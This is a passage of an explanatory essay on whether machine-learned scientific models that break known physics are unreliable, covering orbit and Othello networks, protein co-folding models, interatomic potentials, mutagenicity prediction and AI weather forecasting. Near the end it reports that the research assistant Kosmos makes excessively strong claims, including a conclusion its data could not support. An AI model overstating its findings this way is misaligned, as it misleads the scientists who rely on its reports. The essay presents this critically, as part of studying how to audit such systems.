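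They then trained it on the forces in about 9,000 more systems and applied symbolic regression, software that searches for a short formula to match a set of numbers. On five samples of the network's predictions, the software found five different formulas, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance, so moving a planet twice as far away wouldn't change the force. With a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same software found Newton's law on all five samples, so the task was feasible.

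One objection to the experiment is that a planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so a record of positions can't reveal that mass, which is part of the force formula. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by supplying two correct forces from every test system. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose motions carry information about both masses. The resulting formula was wrong again, with a force that fell exponentially with distance.

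The researchers also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models from 2025. Each model received ten correct forces from each of five solar systems, without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. The test was very small, and much stronger models have appeared since.

The orbit experiment shows that a model can predict almost perfectly without having learned the law that produced its data. The network may still have learned some other law, and a follow-up suggests that a similar network can. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the network the bins' labels instead of numbers. At the start of training, neighbouring bins were as unrelated as distant ones. The network never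 fully learned which bins were close together, so it lacked the accurate map of space it needed to calculate r.

Liu and colleagues supplied plain coordinates and added noise during training, which kept small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use. With two positions, they could read the gravitational force from the network's internal numbers almost perfectly (R² of 0.999). With 100 positions, the R² for force fell to about 0.9, but they could read the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit with an R² of 0.998. The network given 100 positions had apparently fitted ellipses, as Kepler did decades before Newton explained them.

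Two positions are enough for Newton's method because, over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²,

and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is. But this formula doubles any error in the current position. A network that fits an ellipse to 100 positions can average such errors out, and in fact the ellipse-fitting networks predicted the orbits more accurately.

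This complicates the use of known physics as a test of reliability. Kepler's ellipses are established knowledge too, and the network that fitted them would have failed a test for forces even though it predicted more accurately than the network that passed. Newton's law should predict better where Kepler's ellipses no longer hold, for example when a passing star disturbs the planet. Liu and colleagues think that learning the underlying mechanism allows a model to handle such cases, but they simulated only planets on perfect ellipses, so they did not test this. Also, researchers may be able to read a quantity from a network that does not use it to predict.

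### New tasks in a board game

Vafa and colleagues used the board game Othello to look for a link between learning the true structure of a problem and doing well on new tasks. Networks trained on lists of moves suggested legal next moves more than 99 percent of the time. When the researchers trained some of these networks further to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often had pieces wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves. The networks had kept about as much information about the board as their original task required.

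The paper then measured how closely ten networks (five designs, each with and without earlier training on Othello) reflected the state of the board, and how well each learned three new tasks, such as judging whether black or white had more pieces. It reports correlations between 0.46 and 0.97 and concludes that networks that reflected the board more closely did better on the new tasks.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the paper's numbers. The paper reports the correlations without their signs. Recalculating them from the published scores gives about the same sizes, but the correlations with accuracy are negative, reaching −0.96 on the task about pieces along the edge of the board. Most of this negative correlation comes from one untrained network with an extreme score. The sign is still negative among the five trained networks, though five are too few to prove much. The Othello experiment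 is good evidence that a network can make legal moves without representing the whole board, but it doesn't support the claim that a better fit with the board predicts success elsewhere.

### Altered proteins

Chemists can run a similar test on models they use every day. A co-folding model predicts the shape of a protein and the position of a ligand, a smaller molecule that binds to the protein. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* recounts that AlphaFold3, the best-known co-folding model, put the ligand within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of its true position in 80.5 percent of cases on a standard benchmark. It reached 93.2 percent when it was also given the location of the binding site. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) give a figure of about 60 percent for a conventional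 physics-based program on that easier task. They asked whether co-folding models succeed because they have learned how atoms attract and repel each other.

Their main example was CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Positively charged parts of the protein hold the negatively charged end of the ATP. Masters and colleagues changed the 11 amino acids that touch the ATP, in three ways:

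- They replaced all 11 with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the contacts.
- They replaced all 11 with phenylalanine, which is bulky and oily and fills the space.
- They replaced each one with an amino acid of very different size and polarity.

They ran AlphaFold3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 on the altered proteins. With the glycine substitutions, all four models left the ATP in or close to its usual position. With the other changes, the predictions were still heavily biased towards the original site, and some had overlapping atoms. CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so Masters and colleagues repeated the test on a complex that was not, MEK1 bound to a drug-like molecule. Three of the four models had predicted the unaltered complex correctly, and those three kept the molecule in nearly the same place after every change.

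A larger test used AlphaFold3 on 285 proteins with ligands. After each change, more than half of the ligands that AlphaFold3 had placed correctly stayed in the same position. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80 out of 100, 78 percent were within 2 ångströms of the original position before the changes, compared with 42 to 52 percent afterward. AlphaFold3's predictions therefore reflected the chemistry in many cases but not in many others.

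To check what the ligands should have done, Masters and colleagues ran physical simulations:

| Molecule and change | Probability that the ligand stays bound |
|---|---|
| ATP, normal CDK2 | 0.61 |
| ATP, site changed to glycine | 0.42 |
| ATP, site changed to phenylalanine | 0.00 |
| ATP, site changed to dissimilar amino acids | 0.00 |
| Glucose, normal | 0.91 |
| Glucose with one methyl group added | 0.81 |
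| Glucose with two methyl groups added | 0.06 |

The simulations support the criticism that the predictions are physically wrong for two of the three changes to CDK2. The glycine version is a poor test because ATP can still bind to the protein's backbone, so the change need not force it out.

The glucose results show that scientists can be wrong about what accepted theory implies in a particular case, so it helps to calculate the answer before marking a model down. Each added methyl group (a carbon atom with three hydrogens) blocks one of the bonds that hold glucose in its protein. After one was added, Chai-1 moved the glucose out of the binding site, which Masters and colleagues describe as the expected response. But in their simulation, glucose with one methyl group stayed bound 81 percent of the time. The other three models, which hardly moved it, were closer to the simulation.

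No laboratory made the altered proteins, and the simulations are approximations. A co-folding model also outputs a position for every ligand it receives, so it can indicate that a ligand doesn't bind only through low confidence. But the share of ligands that stayed in place hardly depended on confidence. The models' inputs probably explain much of the failure. Most co-folding models search databases for related proteins, and after 11 changes to a long protein the search is likely to return the same relatives as before, giving the network almost the same information.

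Research with measured structures suggests that the failure is not limited to changes that are rare in nature, such as altering 11 amino acids at once. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compared predictions with measurements of how far a single changed amino acid deforms a protein. AlphaFold3 and the newer Boltz-2 both had limited accuracy, particularly for the mutations with the strongest effects.

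Co-folding models seem to have learned some physics. Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, developed a way to sample the full range of shapes that Boltz-2 can generate for a protein, including rare ones. The changes of shape were physically reasonable, but Boltz-2 gave too much weight to shapes like those in its training data. Hasyim takes these results as a sign of both learned physics and memorization. Hasyim also cites a test in which co-folding models correctly opened a hidden pocket in a protein when the right ligand was present.

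### Forces between atoms

The best evidence that results on a physics test can predict success on other tasks comes from interatomic potentials, which calculate the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one. Machine-learned versions approximate the results of density functional theory, a slow quantum-mechanical method, and scientists use them to simulate materials and predict their properties.

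The real forces on atoms follow from the slope of an energy landscape, as the force on a ball follows from the slope of a hill. A ball that goes round a loop and returns to its starting point has gained no energy from the hill. Some models save time by predicting the forces directly instead of deriving them from the energy, so a simulated atom may gain or lose energy by going round a loop. Suppose an atom gains 0.001 electronvolts on each trip round a small loop. After 10,000 trips it has gained 10 electronvolts, enough to break almost any chemical bond.

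Fu, Wood and colleagues (2025) tested energy conservation in *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction*. They ran 81 simulations of metals and seven of large molecules, all unlike the training data. Each simulation covered 100 trillionths of a second with no energy entering or leaving, and they measured how far the total energy drifted.

They then changed their own model, eSEN, one design choice at a time. The standard version had an average energy error of 17.0 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom on test crystals. The error was 17.3 when they limited how many neighbours each atom could have, 17.6 when they removed the smoothing function at the edge of each atom's neighbourhood, and 18.7 when the model predicted forces directly. These errors are close, but all three altered versions broke a known law by failing to conserve energy. On small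 organic molecules, predicting forces directly did more than double the energy error.

Fu and colleagues also compared models from different teams, all trained on the same crystals or a subset of them. The table shows five of these models. The stability score measures how well a model identifies stable crystals, and the best possible score is 1. For heat conduction, a lower error is better.

| Model | Conserves energy | Energy error (eV per atom) | Stability score | Heat conduction error |
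|---|---|---|---|---|
| eSEN | yes | 0.033 | 0.831 | 0.340 |
| eqV2 | no | 0.036 | 0.815 | 1.676 |
| Orb v2 | no | 0.045 | 0.765 | 1.725 |
| MACE | yes | 0.057 | 0.669 | 0.647 |
| CHGNet | no | 0.063 | 0.613 | 1.717 |

The energy error is a good guide to a model's stability score whether or not the model conserves energy, but a bad guide to its accuracy on heat conduction. eqV2 has a much lower energy error than MACE, yet its error on heat conduction is about two and a half times as large. Among models that passed the energy-conservation test, Fu and colleagues found that a lower test error usually meant better predictions of heat conduction and vibration. A chemist can therefore use the conservation test to judge when to trust the ordinary test error for these properties.

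The energy-drift test helps predict how well a model calculates heat conduction because both depend on a smooth energy landscape. Calculating heat conduction requires knowing how the forces change when atoms move very slightly, and a model with a rough landscape gets those changes wrong. The roughness also makes energy drift in a simulation. Predicting a material's stability depends mainly on the energies themselves, and eqV2 came second only to eSEN on that task. A physics test shouldn't be expected to predict success on a task that doesn't depend on the same part of the physics.

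Limiting the number of neighbours and leaving out the smoothing function made predictions of heat conduction much worse but had little effect on several closely related properties that average over a crystal's vibrations. To calculate vibrations, scientists nudge atoms and see how the forces respond. Increasing the nudges from 0.01 to 0.2 ångströms reduced eqV2's average error for entropy from 224 to 26 joules per kelvin per mole, which was better than MACE's 60 with the small nudges. The individual vibration frequencies were still wrong, but at room temperature the entropy averages over so many of them that the errors largely cancel.

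This evidence is limited because Fu and colleagues designed both the test and the model that did best on it, compared only a modest number of models, and judged the properties against quantum-mechanical calculations instead of laboratory measurements. Still, theirs is the only experiment here that compares how models that pass and models that fail a physics test perform on a different task, and finds a clear result.

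### When fewer constraints do better

Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) found in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* that, with enough data, it is often unnecessary to build physical laws into these models. They trained potentials that don't have to give the same energy when a molecule is rotated, and some that don't have to conserve energy. On large datasets, these models could be both faster and more accurate than constrained ones.

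Their explanation is that some laws are much easier to learn from examples than others. To teach a model that rotation doesn't matter, developers can show it rotated copies of the same structure. If a shift of about 0.1 ångströms is the smallest that makes a difference, and the atoms that matter lie within 4 ångströms, the number of copies needed is roughly

4π × 4² / 0.1² ≈ 20,000,

which is feasible, especially since a large dataset already contains similar structures at many angles. Teaching a model that the order in which it receives 30 neighbouring atoms doesn't matter would take 30 × 29 × 28 × … × 1 copies, or about 3 × 10³². So nearly all developers, including Bigi and colleagues, still build that rule in. Conservation of energy is harder to teach by examples, because there is no simple set of copies that demonstrates it.

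These results are evidence against the need for built-in knowledge, but not against output checks. Bigi and colleagues point out that a model that predicts the true forces accurately must also conserve energy to within the size of its errors. Their models therefore come close to obeying the laws, and where small violations could do harm, users can correct them, for example by rotating the structure at random at each step of a simulation. For long simulations with directly predicted forces, they recommend mixing in forces calculated from the energy. Fu and colleagues used unconstrained training as a first stage, training a model to predict forces directly for 60 rounds and then making it conserve energy for another 40. It had a lower error than a model that conserved energy for all 100 rounds, and training took 40 percent less time.

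An ordinary neural network can model a river well without conserving water, as *Capabilities of Deep Learning Models on Learning Physical Relationships* (2021) found for one river basin. *Using Machine Learning to Discover Parsimonious and Physically-Interpretable Representations* (2024) compared such a network with one that has to conserve water. On a skill score where 1 is perfect, the ordinary network did slightly better in the median year, at 0.84 against 0.82. In each network's worst year, the one that conserved water did much better, at 0.53 against 0.32. We would expect this pattern if the law matters mostly in unusual conditions, but a single bad year for each network is weak evidence.

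Adding a rule about evaporation made the water-conserving network worse. *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling* reports that some developers have loosened the conservation rule to allow for unrecorded water, because rain gauges miss some of the water that enters a basin. It adds that how such constraints interact with learning is not fully understood.

### Unreliable, or reliable over a narrower range

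Most of the models that failed these physics tests are still reliable for some tasks. The orbit network predicts orbits, eqV2 identifies stable crystals, and AlphaFold3 usually puts a ligand in the right place when the protein resembles those in its training data. If reliability means being right over a stated range of cases, the failures show that the range is narrower than the test score might suggest. Whether a model is reliable for a particular user depends on whether the user's cases fall within that range. A biologist can accept AlphaFold3's weakness when predicting the structure of a natural protein with a familiar ligand, but not when predicting whether a mutation will stop a drug from binding, because AlphaFold3 often fails to respond to such changes.

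Failed physics checks differ in size and in which uses they affect, so counting them doesn't settle whether a model is reliable. Li and colleagues examined a released flood-forecasting network, which failed 6 of the 11 checks they could apply to it. It narrowly failed the check on warming, with river flow falling by 0.088 per unit of extra demand for evaporation, just short of the required 0.10. Another failure was much larger. When Li and colleagues supplied the same month of weather hour by hour instead of day by day, the predicted flow changed by an amount equal to 74 percent of the rainfall. That would ruin an hourly forecast, but it needn't affect anyone who uses only daily records. A third failure was small but is more worrying in a flood model, because an extra 120 millimetres of rain lowered the predicted flow on some later days.

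Users often can't tell when they are applying a model outside the range where it is reliable. AlphaFold3 kept many ligands in impossible places with high confidence, and its benchmark score could not have revealed this because the benchmark contained real complexes in which the ligand does bind. Masters and colleagues found no clear pattern in protein or ligand type that would show in advance which predictions would fail. Changing the binding site as a test at least exposes the weakness before anyone relies on the model to design a drug.

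## Records of systems in routine use: toxicology, weather forecasting and AI research assistants

Controlled experiments test a model on cases that researchers choose. People who use a model in their daily work can also compare its outputs with what later turns out to be true. Over years, these comparisons can show whether specialists improve a model's results by checking them against established knowledge, and whether a model that fails such checks does badly in practice. Weather forecasters find out within days whether a forecast was right, and toxicologists can check a prediction with a laboratory test if they have enough of the chemical. For many claims that AI research assistants make, the best available standard is a specialist's judgement.

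### Chemicals that damage DNA

Medicines can contain traces of impurities, such as leftover ingredients and by-products of manufacture. Some are mutagenic, meaning they cause mutations in DNA, which can lead to cancer. The standard laboratory check is the Ames test. Researchers take bacteria that cannot grow without a particular nutrient, expose them to the chemical, and count how many mutate and start growing without the nutrient.

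This test is often impossible to run on an impurity. *An assessment of mutagenicity of chemical substances by (quantitative) structure–activity relationship* explains that impurities occur in tiny amounts, come in many kinds and are sometimes unstable, so chemists may be unable to isolate and purify enough of one. If they know its structure, however, they can use a (quantitative) structure–activity relationship, or (Q)SAR, model to predict from that structure whether the impurity is mutagenic.

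A rule-based model consists almost entirely of built-in knowledge. It is a list of structural alerts, which are parts of a molecule that chemists know or suspect will react with DNA. One example is the epoxide, a strained ring of two carbon atoms and an oxygen atom that opens easily and can attach to DNA. A statistical model learns from a database of tested compounds which parts tend to go with a positive Ames test, and it can work without any theory of how chemicals damage DNA.

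In November 2004 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, agreed on principles for judging such models before regulators rely on them, as OECD (2023) recounts. ASCCT's *The New OECD (Q)SAR Assessment Framework* lists five things that a model should have:

1. a defined endpoint, meaning a stated effect that it predicts;
2. an unambiguous algorithm;
3. a defined domain of applicability, meaning the range of chemicals it is meant for;
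4. appropriate measures of goodness-of-fit, robustness and predictivity;
5. a mechanistic interpretation, if possible.

The fourth principle covers statistical validation. The fifth covers fit with established knowledge, but the words "if possible" make it weaker than the others. In notes on the principles, the OECD recognises that science cannot always supply a mechanistic interpretation, and that one model may have several. If chemists can find several mechanisms for the same model, finding one is not very strong evidence that the model is right. Regulators have thus treated a mechanism as evidence whose absence doesn't disqualify a model, which is much how Durán should treat integration in general. They still value mechanisms, and a document that the US Environmental Protection Agency and Health Canada prepared for the OECD (2015) discusses how attention to mechanism can improve such models,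 using cancer as its main example.

In 2014 the ICH, an international body that sets common technical requirements for medicines, issued M7, the first international guideline to let (Q)SAR models replace biological experiments in assessing effects on human health. Companies must use one rule-based and one statistical model. If neither model gives an alert for an impurity, the company may conclude without further testing that it is of no mutagenic concern.

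Using both kinds of model helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose each misses 20 percent of mutagenic impurities. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss the same mutagen 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). But their misses are probably related, because the rules and the statistical models are based on many of the same test results. If the statistical model missed half of the mutagens that the rules missed, both would miss 10 percent.

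### What expert review adds

When the two models disagree, or an impurity falls outside the range a model covers, M7 leaves the conclusion to experts. It also suggests that experts may review any other prediction. For example, a chemist might notice that the part of the molecule that set off an alert also occurs in a closely related compound that tested negative in the Ames test.

The best available figures on whether this helps come from two surveys of drug companies in the United States and Europe. *Use of in silico systems and expert knowledge for structure-based assessment* compares the companies' negative predictivity, the share of "not mutagenic" predictions that are correct. Most companies relied mainly on a rule-based system, and all reached at least 78 percent. The figure often rose above 90 percent with an additional expert step.

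Negative predictivity depends heavily on how many of the chemicals are mutagenic. If 200 of 1,000 impurities are mutagenic, calling all 1,000 harmless gives a negative predictivity of 80 percent. Suppose a model clears 760 of them and 700 of those are harmless, so its negative predictivity is 92 percent. If a chemist then reviews the cleared impurities and withdraws clearance from 100, including 40 of the 60 missed mutagens, 640 of the remaining 660 are harmless, which is 97 percent.

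The chemist could not have raised negative predictivity just by being cautious, because withdrawing 100 impurities at random would on average leave it at 92 percent. It rises only if the chemist withdraws mutagens at a higher rate than harmless compounds, so the increase in the surveys is evidence that expert knowledge added information. But the figures don't show how many harmless impurities the experts also flagged, and a survey of companies is weaker evidence than an experiment that sends a random half of the predictions to experts.

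According to *The importance of expert review to clarify ambiguous situations for (Q)SAR predictions*, expert review can make predictions about as accurate as the Ames test is reproducible. That is close to the best result anyone could observe. If a single Ames test gives the true answer 92 percent of the time, two independent tests of the same compound will agree about 85 percent of the time (0.92² + 0.08²), and even a perfect model will seem wrong in 8 percent of cases.

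M7 doesn't specify how an expert should reach a conclusion. In October 2016 Japanese toxicologists organised a workshop in Tokyo because, according to *Meeting report, ICH M7 relevant workshop*, there was "insufficient scientific consensus" on the process. Toxicologists have since proposed frameworks for it. *Principles and procedures for handling out-of-domain and indeterminate results* uses companies' private data to examine how likely each combination of model results is to miss a mutagen. An expert can start from that likelihood and adjust for what is special about the compound, instead of relying on chemical intuition alone.

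Toxicologists also check how well their established rules predict. A March 2026 safety assessment of an ingredient for plastic food packaging (*Safety assessment of the substance … for use in plastic food contact materials*) considered three impurities. Software that looks for known reaction mechanisms predicted that two of them would bind to DNA. Both also set off an alert for chromosome damage, but the assessment disregarded it because earlier studies had shown that it had no predictive value. More specific checks for a positive Ames test found nothing in these two, and neither a rule-based nor a statistical model flagged any of the three impurities. The plausible mechanism was therefore not decisive. Because toxicologists can discard rules that predict poorly, agreement with the remaining rules is better evidence than agreement with a theory that nobody has tested in this way.

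### Weather models that learn from the past

Conventional weather models use supercomputers to solve the equations of fluid motion and thermodynamics. AI weather models contain few or no such equations. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, give their general form:

weather at time t + Δt = NN(weather at time t),

where NN is a neural network and the time step Δt is often between 6 and 24 hours. Developers train the network on about 40 years of past weather. For a ten-day forecast with a 24-hour step, they run it ten times, each time on its own previous output.

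These models get some physics from their training data, usually a reanalysis, which is a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. They still contain much less physics than a conventional model, and meteorologists had good reasons to expect poor forecasts. Edward Lorenz, a founder of chaos theory, was among those who doubted that anyone could forecast the weather well from past data alone, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that doing so would take about 10³⁰ years of training data.

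The forecasts have been excellent. In August 2026 Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reported that its model's three-day forecasts of tropical cyclones were on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, in a test on storms from 2023 and 2024. Results from the current hurricane season are more convincing, because the storms formed after the developers trained the model. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center. Through 6 September, DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks better than every other publicly available model in the comparison, and it beat the center's official forecasts by as much as 30 percent at five days. Its forecasts of storm strength were only about as good as the official ones, and the best came from HCCA, a method that combines several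 models and corrects their biases.

In October Hurricane Isaias came ashore near Destin in Florida. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that conventional models at first predicted landfall in Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted the right part of Florida from the beginning. A single storm is weak evidence, but this result is consistent with the season's averages.

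The success also contradicted meteorologists' belief that accurate forecasts of a storm's strength needed very fine spatial detail because the processes around its core are small. DeepMind's model uses data at a resolution of 28 kilometres, which Google DeepMind describes as 100 times coarser than what traditional models use, and nobody fully understands why that is enough. A reviewer who judged the design by its fit with accepted meteorology would have had sound reasons to reject it.

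### Physical tests of weather models

Good forecasts do not show whether a model has learned how the atmosphere works. To find out, Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, disturbed the atmosphere in an early AI model, Pangu-Weather, and watched what followed. They first needed an atmosphere that would otherwise stand still. Let N be the model and x̄ the average weather of a season. The model would change x̄ a little at each step, by N(x̄) − x̄, so they subtracted that change every time:

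x(t + 1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f,

where f is any disturbance that they keep adding, such as heat. If f is zero and the weather starts at x̄, the right-hand side is N(x̄) − N(x̄) + x̄ = x̄, so nothing moves. Any movement must come from the disturbance. They ran four experiments:

- They added a little heat each day over part of the tropics. The winds near it formed a pattern that theorists had worked out decades before, and waves spread towards the poles over 20 days.
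- They placed a trough of low pressure over the winter North Pacific. It grew into storms with fronts, and smaller storms formed behind it.
- They lowered the pressure in one region, about five kilometres up, without adding any wind. After one hour air was flowing into the low, and by six hours it had turned to flow around it, as the Earth's rotation requires.
- They planted weak areas of low pressure in the subtropical Atlantic. Those shallower than about 5 hectopascals stayed weak, and deeper ones became hurricanes. When they removed all the water vapour, a strong one died away.

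Hakim and Masanam had expected Pangu-Weather to fail. Nothing in its training stopped a local disturbance from instantly changing the weather on the other side of the world, and the smooth average conditions were unlike any day in its training data. The model could well have contradicted known physics, so its success is good evidence that it had learned some. However, the evidence is qualitative. The researchers chose the experiments subjectively and did not run them on a physics-based model for comparison.

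The same model has done badly in other tests. In the real atmosphere, small errors grow faster than large ones, because they start in small, quick processes such as individual clouds and spread to whole weather systems. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect. Selz and Craig found that AI weather models lack this effect. In these models, a small error grows at the same rate whatever its size.

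This matters for estimating how far ahead anyone could ever forecast. Suppose, using invented numbers, that errors in a model double every 1.5 days. Each time forecasters halve the error in their measurements, they gain another 1.5 days, without limit. With the butterfly effect, each halving gains less than the one before. If the gains were 1.5 days, then 0.75, then 0.375 and so on, they would never add up to more than 3 days, however good the instruments. A scientist who used an AI model to study the limits of forecasting would therefore get a badly wrong answer.

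This hardly matters for tomorrow's forecast, because today's measurements contain fairly large errors, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that large errors grow in much the same way in AI and physics-based models.

They also trained networks to work out earlier weather from later weather. One network "predicted" the past usefully up to 6.5 days back, compared with 9.1 days forward. This should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing destroy information, as when milk spreads through coffee, and small errors grow very quickly when scientists run the equations backwards.

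Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace both oddities to the training data, which leave out the smallest and fastest processes. They tested this on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at long time steps, forecast them well but had no butterfly effect and could run backwards. In networks trained on the full data, small errors grew quickly and backward runs diverged, as physics predicts, but the forecasts were about seven times worse.

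The official versions of Pangu-Weather show the same trade-off. The version with a 24-hour step gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days but had no butterfly effect. The version with a 1-hour step matched the real growth of errors more closely, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. This comparison is less controlled than the one with the simplified atmosphere, because the 1-hour version has to run 24 times as often and can add a new error each time. It also produced small-scale variations that were barely present in its training data, so it was not more realistic in every respect.

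In these cases, the models that fit known physics better made worse forecasts, so anyone who used the butterfly effect as a general test of reliability would have picked the worse model. This is probably because the accurate networks had learned the average effect of small processes on large ones without having to follow each small process and its errors.

### What daily verification can replace

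Forecasters can judge a model's prediction of next week's storm track by the model's record, without asking whether it has the physics right. They issue predictions several times a day and soon learn how good they were. Leakage is impossible, since tomorrow's weather cannot be in today's training data. Forecasters don't need to know which patterns the model relies on, as long as those patterns continue to predict the weather. Few scientific models have been tested so often and so quickly on data that didn't exist when they were trained.

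However, a record covers only the quantities that people score. The European weather centre's AI model looked very promising on storm tracks in 2025, but Lowry calls it "absolutely atrocious" on strength, where it did worse than a simple average of past storms. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, describe underestimated strength as a persistent problem with AI weather models. The way developers train the models can cause this problem. In ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts*, a version with additional training on long forecasts predicted tracks well but greatly underestimated strength. Leaving the long forecasts out of the training kept most of the gain on tracks and removed much of the bias. The centre introduced a correction in August 2026 that cut the error by a factor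 of three in tests on the 2025 season. Checking forecasts against observations revealed the fault and the size of the improvement without any physical theory, but only because people measured storm strength as well as position.

A record also applies only to one version of a model. DeepMind is already running an experimental successor to the model that did so well, and the successor has to build its own record. Physical tests like those of Hakim and Masanam are useful for a new version because they take much less time than a hurricane season.

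Rare events are the hardest case. If a certain kind of storm comes once in 50 years, a two-year record has about a 4 percent chance (1 − 0.98²) of containing one. According to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, one known failure of AI weather models is that they cannot forecast "gray swans", extreme events that are physically possible but have never occurred in the record. Sun and colleagues studied this problem in 2025 using storms stronger than any in a model's training data. Thousands of accurate forecasts of ordinary weather don't show whether a model can forecast such storms, which are the ones people most need to be warned about.

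For gray swans, scientists have to rely on physical knowledge. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, took the conditions before Hurricane Fiona, which went north over the Atlantic in 2022, and used a weather model to search for small changes that would make it hit the US coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. They found a storm with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. Nobody can compare that storm with observations, because it never happened. Planners who want to design sea walls for it can only check whether its structure makes physical sense and whether other models, preferably physics-based ones, produce it from the same initial conditions.

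Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center still decide what the public hears. Dan Brown, who heads its operations, says in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that single models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next, and that specialists choose among models, blend them and look at live aircraft and satellite data. Brown thinks the specialist has become more important than ever. The track figures don't support this on accuracy alone, because the official forecasts were worse than DeepMind's. But Lowry explains that the center knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency, since officials cannot order an evacuation, cancel it and order it again every six hours. Comparing the center's errors with the model's therefore doesn't isolate the specialists' judgement.

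### Auditing an AI research assistant

AI research assistants make many kinds of claims, and later observations don't routinely test them as they do weather forecasts. Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a broad question and works for up to 12 hours. In an average run it reads 1,500 papers, writes 42,000 lines of code and produces a few reports in which every statement cites a paper or an analysis. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to check them without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The scientists judged 79.4 percent of the statements to be accurate.

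| Kind of statement | What the scientists looked for | Share accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | The same result from their own analysis | 85.5% |
| Literature | Support in published papers | 82.1% |
| Synthesis | Whether the interpretation holds | 57.9% |

These percentages correspond to 47 of 55, 23 of 28 and 11 of 19 statements. With only 19 statements, the 95 percent confidence interval for synthesis runs from about 36 to 77 percent, and it should be wider because all the statements came from three reports. Mitchener and colleagues, many of whom work for the company, also chose the reports. Systems in late 2026 are much stronger than those of 2025, so the figures are more useful for comparing kinds of statement than for judging current assistants.

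"Accurate" means something different in each row. A data analysis counts as accurate if it can be reproduced, but it can still mislead if the dataset is biased. A statement about the literature counts as accurate if a scientist finds papers that support it, but those papers may be wrong. Only the synthesis row covers interpretations of the results. The scientists had no measurements to check these against, so some of the 42 percent they rejected may have been right.

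There is independent reason to think that most of the rejections were fair, though. Mitchener and colleagues say that Kosmos tends to make excessively strong claims and to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. In one test, Kosmos received unpublished measurements of chemicals in the brains of cooled mice. Its estimates for the 15 most affected chemicals almost exactly matched those of the scientists who had collected the data, and it reached the same conclusion, that the brain was recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. But it also ruled out that the brain was making new ones. The data could not support that, because they showed only how much of each chemical was present at one moment, not how fast it was forming. A biochemist can spot this error from general knowledge of metabolism, but recalculating the same numbers would not reveal it.

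An 80 percent success rate is also less reassuring when claims build on each other. Each line of argument in a Kosmos report contains about 25 claims. If each claim independently had a 79.4 percent chance of being right, about five would be wrong on average, and the chance that all 25 were right would be 0.3 percent. A reader has to find the wrong claims, and Mitchener and colleagues know of no reliable way to automate that.

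### When the expert's answer is wrong

Using experts as the standard assumes that they are right more often than the system they judge. That assumption is no longer safe in theoretical physics. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists, each with a hard-to-guess numerical answer. A leading expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. The best AI agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of the 50.

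Astra's results looked worse at first because the team had marked several more of its answers wrong. When the team rechecked these answers with the specialists who had set the problems, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. After the specialists corrected the errors, all of these answers turned out to be right. The one problem that Astra and all the other agents failed was unusual in that it asked for the equation behind a given curve and involved some wordplay.

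A small calculation shows how an imperfect standard distorts a score. Suppose, for illustration, that experts get 90 percent of such problems right and an agent gets 98 percent right, that their errors are unrelated, and that they never arrive at the same wrong number. Out of 1,000 problems:

- both are right on 882;
- only the agent is right on 98;
- only the expert is right on 18;
- both are wrong on 2.

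The agent would score 88 percent instead of 98 percent if it were graded against the experts' answers. It is right on 98 of the 118 problems where it and the experts differ, or 83 percent, so an expert who took every disagreement as the agent's mistake would usually be wrong.

Physicists could recover from this because anyone with the necessary skill can repeat a calculation to settle the dispute, and the specialists accepted the corrections to their own work. There is no such procedure for disagreements over interpretation, like those in the Kosmos audit. The expert both checks the interpretation and sets the standard for it, so nobody can tell from an audit whether the assistant or the expert is mistaken.

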